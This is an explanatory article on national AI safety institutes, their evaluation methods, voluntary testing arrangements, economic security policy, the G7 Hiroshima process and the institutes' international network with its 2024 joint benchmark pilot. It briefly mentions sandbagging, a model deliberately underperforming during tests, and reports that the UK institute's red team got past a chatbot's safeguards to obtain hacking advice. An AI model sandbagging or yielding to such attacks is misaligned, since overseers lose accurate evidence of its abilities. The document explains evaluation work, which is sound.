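# National AI safety institutes in international coordination and economic security policy

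## What an AI safety institute does, and what economic security policy is

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on the risks they pose, usually without the power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and other governments, including those of Canada and Australia, have since set up similar bodies. Official names vary, and several have changed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. The American one was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for more than a year, then was renamed again in October 2026.

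The testing is laboratory work, but it has become a matter of foreign and trade policy because firms in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. Nearly every other state therefore depends on those firms and their governments to find out what the models can do. Over the same period, governments have also come to treat AI as a matter of economic security, which means protecting their technology and supply chains and building up their own industry.

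### Frontier models and how institutes test them

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse images, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day, so a model loses its frontier status once better ones overtake it. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments singled out frontier models because nobody fully understands their abilities or can easily predict them. The governments' main worries included cyberattacks and biotechnology.

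Developers release such models in two ways. Many keep the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers, on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter what is then called an open-weight model. A company can repair or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, so a warning about an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights.

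An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as central to everything the early institutes did. Evaluations usually test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, or act without supervision, and how well its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. To measure hacking ability, testers can count how many capture-the-flag exercises a model solves, each of which requires it to find a piece of information somewhere in a computer system. For biology, they can run an uplift study, in which some participants do a task with the model's help and others do it with only an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helped.

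Institutes evaluate models both before and after release. Testing before release leaves the developer time to add safeguards or delay the launch, but the developer has to give the institute access to the unreleased model. After release, testers don't need the developer to grant special access, especially if the model is open-weight. In April 2026, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release, NIST reported. Testing after release can also detect abilities that appear only once users have connected a model to new tools or trained it further.

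In red-teaming, a team plays the attacker and searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, rather than working through a fixed list of tasks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The AI Security Institute writes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work has two purposes: showing governments what the risks are and making developers' products more secure. The second purpose gives developers a commercial reason to take part.

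None of these methods can show that a model is safe. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or the testers may have set it up badly. Scores are too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, and too low if the model performs below its ability during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, add that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school.

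### From a test result to a standard

A standard is a common, repeatable rule or procedure for doing something or judging the result. A single test result is not enough to establish one. If two institutes measure the same model's hacking skill, but one allows ten attempts at each task and the other allows one, their figures will differ, and neither government can tell whether the model or the method explains the gap. Much of the institutes' standards work is settling such details, which is a problem of metrology, the science of measurement.

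The next step is to publish the method for others to criticise. NIST has published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited public comment on the draft until 31 March 2026 and observed that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST introduced a companion publication on the statistics of benchmark results. Developers are not required to follow either document.

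Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations and industry negotiate a text. They work slowly because they have to include everyone. Araujo and colleagues expected the institutes to contribute mainly expertise and speed. They distinguish developing a standard (finding and describing the best practice) from setting one (turning it into something companies have to follow). Setting a standard requires legal authority. In the EU, for example, a company that does not follow the AI Act's code of practice has to prove by other, more burdensome means that it complies with the law.

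*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, describes what may be a shorter route to a standard, starting from the practical experience of running tests. If several institutes agree on the best steps for evaluating a given danger, and their governments write those steps into domestic rules, a standard exists without a long negotiation. Companies would also gain, since they would rather go through one evaluation than repeat similar ones in every country. The argument is plausible for benchmarks but weaker for red-teaming, where the result depends on the attackers' ingenuity. NIST warned in its 2024 standards plan that red-teaming might need further study before anyone could standardise it.

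### Why an institute is not a regulator

Most AI safety institutes lack a regulator's power to give orders and punish those who disobey, so they cannot block a model's release or compel a company to show it to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the UK institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The American arrangement is also voluntary. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

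The main exception is the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission. It represents the EU among the institutes and runs evaluations as they do, but it also enforces the AI Act. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in keeping testing separate from regulation. Without regulatory duties, an institute can stay small, hire researchers who would avoid an ordinary bureaucracy, and stay out of political fights over the AI industry. Companies may also talk more openly to a body that cannot fine them. But they also note a concern that a cosy voluntary arrangement weakens the demand for real regulation, and they concede that rules might be technically sounder if one agency did both jobs. Voluntary access also depends partly on the threat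 of compulsion, since companies that refuse may expect a stricter law.

The disagreement is about what happens when a test result would cost a company money. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the institute disagree about a risk. The committee proposes keeping the institute as it is and adding a separate regulator. Ministers would decide which risks the country accepts, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Ada Lovelace Institute had called for a regulator with similar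 powers in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government has so far kept the voluntary system, though its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined in August to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Economic security: protecting, promoting, partnering

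Economic security has no settled definition, and Fabry, Kohler-Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Economic Security Strategies*, describe defining it as a challenge in itself. The European Commission, in *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), defines it as the ability to keep the EU secure through a strong and resilient economy, by anticipating, deterring and responding to threats that arise from economic ties with the rest of the world. The Council of the EU, in *European economic security*, lists the dangers as fragile supply chains, leaks of technology, attacks on critical infrastructure, and coercion by trading partners. Economic security policy differs from ordinary trade policy in its willingness to accept economic costs in return for being less vulnerable, and the Commission accepts that the EU, its member states and its industry will sometimes have to bear those costs.

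The EU sorts its measures under the headings protect, promote and partner, and the same headings serve well for other governments.

Protecting means keeping technology out of the wrong hands. The strongest tool is the export control, a legal requirement to get permission before sending technology to foreign persons or countries. In October 2022, for example, the United States began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. American rules can also apply inside the country, when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. Research security covers less visible ways that knowledge leaks, such as through joint projects with foreign universities or funding from foreign partners. The EU's 2023 strategy led to risk assessments of four critical technologies, including AI.

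Promoting means strengthening one's own industry, with public funding or with help in selling abroad. For example, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the United Kingdom could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems are safe and work as their makers claim. The country's reputation in testing, which its institute did much to build, would then help British firms win customers.

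Partnering means joining with friendly states to secure supply chains, do research together or coordinate controls. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The aim was to have some influence over a technology that the United States and China dominate.

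Economic security policy also covers standards. The European Commission counts the possibility that other countries take the lead in setting international standards among the risks to its infrastructure. Whoever writes the procedure for testing a product has some say over which products pass, and firms that already follow that procedure have a head start. An institute that drafts a test method may therefore be doing industrial policy, even if its staff don't intend to. Fabry and colleagues raise the broader concern that economic security measures may together fragment the world economy over time and hamper joint action on common dangers such as pandemics. The same concern applies to AI risk, which is also a common danger.

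### How an institute acts abroad

The most technical part of institutes' foreign work is exchanging test methods and findings. Institutes lend each other software, compare results or test the same model together. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. An institute with few engineers can gain a great deal from such exchanges. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a 2026 paper on cooperation between national approaches to AI, names mutual recognition of risk assessments as another goal of the institutes' international network. One state would accept another's assessment instead of repeating it. The obstacle is confidentiality, because a company that trusts one government with an unreleased model may not want its details shared with many others.

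An institute can also contribute to standards by sending experts to international bodies or by showing how two sets of national rules correspond. The Japanese institute has published a crosswalk, a point-by-point comparison of Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A firm that follows one can see how much of the other it already meets.

The institutes advise at international summits, where ministers do the negotiating. They are most useful there for establishing what is known, so that delegations at least argue from the same facts. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the UK institute houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from the countries that attended the 2023 summit.

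Finally, governments can name their institutes in agreements between states. Diplomats and trade officials choose the terms of these agreements, and the institute's work becomes one item in a larger bargain. For example, the Technology Prosperity Deals, non-binding memoranda that the United States signed with allies in autumn 2025, include cooperation between institutes alongside plans for research and industry. By contrast, the British and American institutes themselves made the memorandum under which they began joint testing.

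The four activities make different demands on an institute. Colleagues abroad want results they can trust regardless of which country's product does badly, while a trade ministry wants help for its own country's firms. The record from 2023 to 2026 can help to answer whether one body can be a trusted technical partner for other states and also help its own country compete. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues asked how states that take competitive measures against each other could cooperate smoothly on AI. NIST has since combined both aims, describing the part that CAISI, the American centre, plays in the international network as a way to advance technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

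The two roles need not conflict, since a ministry and an ally can both use accurate measurements, and a state gains influence when others trust its tests. That trust depends largely on whether outsiders can check the work. Any competent laboratory can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's and repeat CAISI's tests. With a closed American model, only those given access by the company can repeat them, and everyone else has to take the institute's word.

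## 2023 to 2024: the Hiroshima AI Process and the first institutes

Governments began to coordinate on advanced AI in 2023. Ministers from the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, wrote voluntary rules for the organisations that build AI systems. Meanwhile, the United Kingdom hired researchers to test those systems and invited other governments to a summit about their dangers. Japan led the G7 talks and followed them by setting up its own institute in February 2024.

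### The Hiroshima mandate

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the previous November had brought generative AI to a mass public. The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, and *Ｇ７広島サミット* ("G7 Hiroshima Summit", 2023), an extract from Japan's Cabinet Office, reproduces the digital paragraphs of their communiqué. The leaders observed that international governance of new digital technologies had not necessarily kept up with the technologies. They instructed their ministers to establish a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, which would discuss generative AI by the end of the year in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum in which governments and experts run joint projects.

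The leaders suggested that the talks cover governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. They did not list weapons or cyberattacks, which soon became the institutes' main concerns. They accepted that each member might choose its own policy instruments, so they sought interoperability rather than a common law. National rules could differ but should be compatible enough for a company to meet several sets of them without starting again each time.

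At the same summit, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, also linked AI to trade. He asked for help in quickly setting up an international body to promote the free flow of data between states that trust one another's protections, and presented this as a step towards trustworthy AI.

### The framework of December 2023

On 7 September 2023 the G7 ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and told their ministers to finish the rest of the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December in a statement from the G7 (2023).

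The framework has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and a programme of joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. One of these projects, the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, was a competition to find and test ideas against disinformation. The principles and the code matter most for what came later. In shortened form, organisations that develop advanced AI should, under the eleven principles:

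1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before release and after it;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use, and deal with them;
3. report publicly what a system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it;
4. share information and report incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academics;
5. adopt and publish policies for governance and risk management;
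6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
7. mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to systems that address great problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
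11. control the data they feed in, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The principles covered only developers in October, but in December the ministers extended them to all "AI actors", from designers and providers to users, where each principle is applicable. Users of open-source systems are not exempt. The ministers also added a twelfth principle, under which all AI actors should promote responsible use, improve people's digital literacy and share information about new risks.

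The code of conduct remains aimed at developers of the most advanced systems, though companies, universities, public bodies and civil society organisations may all endorse it. It expands the eleven principles into practical steps, which the *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets out in full. Under the code, developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing, including red-teaming, in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, above all before release. They should also keep records of datasets and decisions so that others can trace a fault to its cause.

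The code also lists risks to test for, and these go well beyond the topics the G7 raised in May. The list starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking. It also covers dangers to health and safety, such as interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The remaining risks are bias and breaches of privacy, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. Within five months the G7 had moved from copyright and disinformation to something close to the list of dangers that safety institutes now test for, though it kept the older topics.

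For each significant new release, a developer should publish a transparency report covering the evaluations it ran, the system's likely effects on society, its performance limits and the results of red-teaming. Developers should keep model weights in an environment few people can enter, and guard against insider threats as carefully as they guard their most valuable trade secrets. These security provisions also serve an economic purpose, because they make it harder for criminals or a rival state to steal a model.

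The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance", and each government may put it into practice in its own way while it develops more lasting rules. The firmest passage concerns systems that developers should not build or deploy at all, such as those that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. The G7 did not appoint anyone to decide whether a system falls into this category, but it promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others. That promise led to the reporting framework, a questionnaire for companies that the OECD launched on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

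The ministers described the framework as the first successful international one to combine principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes it as the first such package that G7 leaders had agreed on, and adds that the code aligns closely with existing policies in every member state. That overlap helps explain how seven governments and the EU could agree so fast. It probably also limited the code's effect inside the G7, because companies that already met their own government's expectations had little to change. The code had more to offer states with no AI policy of their own, since it gave them a ready-made text.

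### The Friends Group

Japan took the text to those states in May 2024, after the G7 presidency had passed to Italy. Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris on 2 May, alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. He said it was a voluntary framework for countries that support the spirit of the process, and that members would work to implement the principles and the code. Ministers from Mexico and Singapore spoke in support, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined online.

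The group began with 49 countries and regions (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The EU and its 27 member states made up 28 of them, so most members from outside the G7 were European. The remaining members included Australia, India, South Korea, Thailand, Laos, the United Arab Emirates and five Latin American countries. China and all African countries were absent. By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 members, and 38 organisations belonged to a parallel Partners' Community (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

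Joining commits a government to very little, since a member endorses the spirit of the process and accepts no enforceable duty. The group's value is mainly diplomatic. It gives Japan regular meetings with governments that have little say over how American and Chinese firms build AI, and a common text to discuss with them. Japan is open about its own interest in this. *AI Diplomacy*, a page in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' section on economic diplomacy, presents the process under an introduction about AI's direct influence on national power. There the ministry lists "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" as an aim alongside the global expansion of Japan's AI business.

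### Bletchley and the first two institutes

The British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders' statement. The G7 had recommended independent external testing in its code of conduct but had not said who should do it. At Bletchley, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a state body that could do this testing.

Unlike the Hiroshima talks, the summit dealt with frontier models and included China. Every participating government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists two sources of substantial risk: deliberate misuse of models, and loss of control over models that behave in ways humans did not intend. Seven leading developers shared their policies on nine areas of safety (Araujo et al., 2024). Thirty of the jurisdictions at the summit commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI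 Safety Report.

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to build up state expertise in the most capable models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The government placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology so that technical staff and policy officials worked in one organisation. It recruited well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on methods for supervising AI systems through debate. By October 2024 it was the only institute to have published significant work on concrete evaluations. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act on their own, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. It had also released its testing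 software, Inspect, as open source.

The United States instead put its institute in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, but it had only about a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024. Its early publications were in keeping with NIST's work and included a strategic vision and a draft guideline on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements on testing and research with Anthropic and OpenAI. The funding gap between the two institutes was smaller than it looks, because the British sum had to last until 2030, which comes to around £15 million a year. But the British institute had a larger staff, with dozens of researchers already employed.

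The British institute has since changed its name to the AI Security Institute, and responsibility for it has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, set out this move and divided the science department's functions among other ministries. In September the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's website was out of date in October 2026, still describing it as a research organisation within the science department.

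The move brings the testers closer both to the centre of power and to the officials who want the country to use more AI. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service at the same time. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign investment for security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

### Inside the Japan AI Safety Institute

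Japan founded its institute, J-AISI, on 14 February 2024, according to an economy ministry notice reproduced in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). Its secretariat works inside an existing agency, IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. IPA was then called the Information-technology Promotion Agency and is now the Innovation Platform Agency.

Slides from July 2026 describe the committee system that the government built around the secretariat (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five related organisations. These are IPA and four research bodies: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, and two national institutes, one for industrial science and one for communications technology. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety and passes it down. A steering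 committee, chaired by the institute's executive director, assesses the projects that follow from the policy, and the secretariat reports back on plans and results.

The council's members include the Ministry of Defence, the National Police Agency, the National Cybersecurity Office and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the prime minister's national security council. Membership gives these agencies a direct view of the institute's work and some influence over its direction. But the ministries for health, agriculture, transport and education are also members, and nearly everything J-AISI has published is for businesses, so it is not a security agency.

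The institute has three roles. It supports the government by studying AI safety and examining evaluation methods and standards. It serves as a national hub that collects knowledge from industry and universities and brings the two together. It also works with counterparts abroad towards an international consensus.

The Japan AI Safety Institute defines safety broadly. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and covers physical, psychological and economic risks. The British institute's early tests, by contrast, concentrated on what the most capable models could do if misused. Japan's broader definition follows from the Hiroshima texts and suits an institute that answers to a dozen ministries.

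J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. By its own count, the British institute had about 200, and the American centre and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each. J-AISI's budget is not public. Araujo and colleagues marked it as unclear in 2024, and the institute's 2026 status report includes no figure. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo, where she is now also group chief data officer. She had earlier worked in IBM Japan's research and software laboratories. Between March and July 2026 the institute went from six teams to three, which cover strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The government's December 2025 plan to double the staff immediately was part of a later expansion.

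The institute acknowledges several weaknesses. AI specialists are scarce, and limits on civil servants' pay make them hard to hire. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization", in which people from many bodies work under different rules for handling information. It also finds it difficult to respond quickly because it must work through several layers of governance, which matters when developers may give testers only a short time with a new model. However, ministries should find it easier to use a guide in their own policies if many of them contributed to it than if it came from a single laboratory.

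### J-AISI's guides and the crosswalk

Guides are the institute's main product. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety lists what developers and providers should check and gives them a common vocabulary for explaining the results. The March 2025 version added material on systems that handle images as well as text. The Guide to Red Teaming Methodology, first published in 2024, describes how to attack one's own system. The institute's March 2025 revision added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype, so that a company could repeat the exercise.

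Companies still found it hard to turn the guides into actual tests, because they had to choose questions and assemble data themselves. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released an open-source tool that runs checks based on both guides, with the datasets included. About ten companies then joined a task force to say what the tool lacked for their own work. The institute has also issued:

- a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems (March 2025);
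- a guidebook on data quality (version 1.01, December 2025);
- a book on responding to AI incidents (January 2026);
- two guides for companies that appoint a chief AI officer (March 2026).

These are useful for a hospital or bank that buys an AI system, but less useful for judging whether a new frontier model can help someone build a weapon. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described Japan as "downstream" in evaluation, likely to adopt methods that the British and American institutes had developed first, and noted that J-AISI had announced it would not do research and development. The open-source tool goes somewhat beyond that forecast, but J-AISI's 2026 report still listed an in-house capability for evaluating the misuse of frontier models as a future task.

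The crosswalk between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and NIST's risk framework is an example of J-AISI's work on interoperability in the G7's sense. It can help a company that works with both without either government having to change its text. The guidelines, issued by the economy and communications ministries, are voluntary and cover developers, providers and users. J-AISI and the economy ministry jointly run the study group that keeps them up to date, and version 1.2 appeared in March 2026.

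A crosswalk shows that two documents cover the same subject, but not that two testers would reach the same verdict on the same product. It also goes out of date whenever either side revises its text. J-AISI has since tried to standardise the crosswalk procedure so that others can compare guides and test datasets in the same way, and planned a discussion paper on it for March 2026.

The institute's work on formal standards has a more openly national purpose. Its staff serve as secretaries in Japan's work for the ISO committee on AI and chair the groups that draft the Japanese versions of two standards. In another project they study conformity assessment, which means checking a product or an organisation against a standard. The project aims for "a winning scenario for Japan", and staff met experts in Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland as part of it.

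### The ten members and the European exception

The Network, an international group whose launch the United States led in November 2024, has ten members. The table combines 2024 funding figures from Araujo and colleagues with staff numbers that J-AISI reported in March 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from both sources.

| Member | Body and host | Founded | Staff or budget | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
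| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, Cabinet Office | November 2023 | £100 million until 2030; about 200 staff | None over companies |
| United States | Centre within NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25; about 60 staff | None over companies |
| Japan | J-AISI, secretariat in IPA | February 2024 | Budget not public; about 30 staff | None over companies |
| European Union | AI Office, European Commission | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up; about 60 staff | Enforces the AI Act |
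| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Took on the role in May 2024 | $37 million to set up in 2022 | — |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million | — |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | By October 2024 | — | — |
| Australia | — | After October 2024 | — | — |
| South Korea | — | After October 2024 | — | — |
| Kenya | — | No institute by October 2024 | — | — |

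The budgets cover different periods and tasks, so they are a poor guide to which body is strongest. Singapore's money, for instance, paid for a research centre that existed before the government gave it the new role, and the centre's later funding is unclear.

The EU's AI Office differs from the national institutes because it was created to apply a law. The EU had begun designing its AI law in 2021, before anyone had proposed a safety institute. The office has a unit for AI safety, its work on general-purpose models centres on evaluations, and it began a technical dialogue with the US institute in July 2024.

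Because the AI Office can enforce the law, its findings may lead to a legal case, whereas the worst result of showing an unreleased model to the British institute is usually an unwelcome report. A company may therefore hesitate to let an institute it trusts share findings with Brussels. Araujo and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, asking how information about models would flow between a body that only does research and one inside a regulator. However, the same legal power gives the AI Office less reason to fear that a company will refuse to cooperate.

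### Early criticisms

In an October 2024 study, Araujo, Fort and Guest counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. They called the British, American and Japanese bodies the "first wave" because all three followed the model Britain had set around the Bletchley summit. The study is now mainly a record of what people expected of the institutes at the time and what worried their critics.

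Some critics complained that the institutes were too specialised. Some researchers said that tests for extreme dangers neglected bias and fairness, and that companies could game benchmarks and red-teaming. Interest groups in the United States argued that any focus on safety would slow American firms in their race with China, and groups in Europe said much the same about the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes should publish their priorities and the reasons for them, so that critics could see what would come later. The complaint about competitiveness proved more influential, judging by the changes of name and mandate in London and Washington in 2025. Japan had less to change, since its definition of safety already included fairness and its institute already had innovation among its aims.

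Critics also feared that institutes would grow too close to the companies whose models they tested. The authors recommended openness and leaving enforcement to other agencies. Openness is difficult because companies want to protect their trade secrets, and an institute that publishes everything may not get access to the next model. The authors saw signs in France of a second wave, in which governments would value innovation as much as safety. They thought this approach might appeal more to developing countries.

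The other main criticism was duplication. Standards bodies such as ISO already existed, and the UN represented far more countries than the wealthy group that had founded the institutes. China wanted international cooperation to run mainly through the UN. The institutes also risked repeating one another's work, since most planned the same general evaluations. Araujo and colleagues proposed a division of labour in which Japan and the Netherlands would specialise in governing computing power, because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain, while Britain and Canada concentrated on research. J-AISI's guides show no sign that Japan took this up. Araujo and colleagues also sketched a network in which an inner circle would see most of the information and accept limits on its use, while outer circles would have less access and more freedom.

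The study did not treat all repetition as waste, because a second institute may catch what the first missed. That works only if the two can compare their results, and when the study appeared, the institutes had hardly begun to develop common methods.

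## 2024 to mid-2025: the institutes' network and its joint tests

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, giving the institutes a standing forum for comparing their methods. By July 2025, members had published results from three joint testing exercises. They ran these mainly to learn why competent teams can test the same model and get different answers, so the scores matter less than why they differed.

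### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the summit's declaration. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced in Seoul the creation of a network.

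Membership changed between the Seoul statement and the network's launch. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become individual members, although the EU joined. Kenya joined without having signed and was the only African member.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* had urged the network's members to state their objectives, deliverables and timelines, and had warned that collaboration carries real costs. The members met part of that request at the launch. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations. They set four priorities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and inclusion and information sharing. The US institute was the first chair. The San Francisco meeting dealt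 with AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and risk assessment. The members agreed that risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These qualities were broad enough for any government to endorse, and the members still had to work out how to put them into practice.

The Network has no underlying treaty, and its launch gave it no common budget or power to bind its members. They promised to share findings "as appropriate" and left the details of governance for discussion. Governments and foundations made separate pledges totalling more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. That total appears to include only one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million commitment. It also includes $3.8 million from the US development agency for a broader programme on responsible AI in partner countries.

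On the same day, the United States announced a domestic task force, led by its institute, to test models for national security risks with the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency. One of the task force's stated aims was to maintain American leadership in AI, which gave the Network's first chair a competitive goal alongside its cooperative role.

### The pilot: three teams and one model

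The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test in October and November 2024, with input from other members. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so no company had to share confidential information with ten governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to check whether a model invents answers. MMMLU measures general knowledge in 14 languages.

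Each team wrote down its settings, and technical experts met weekly to compare them. They also used two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the two worked together. The table shows results for the two benchmarks that all three teams ran. The SQuAD figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

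| Team | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five points. They shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software extracted the final answer. A model that reasons correctly can be marked wrong if it runs out of space or writes the answer in an unexpected form. After the teams corrected these problems, their scores were within two points of one another.

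On SQuAD 2.0, the American team got almost ten points more out of the same model than the British team did because it had spent more time improving its prompts. Neither team had made a mistake. Measuring the most a model can do requires heavily optimised prompts, while a plainer set-up may be better for predicting how it will behave for an ordinary user. The members discussed registering their plans before a test and reporting a range of scores for different prompting strategies.

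Only the American team ran MMMLU, and it found that the model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The team had supplied examples of reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap.

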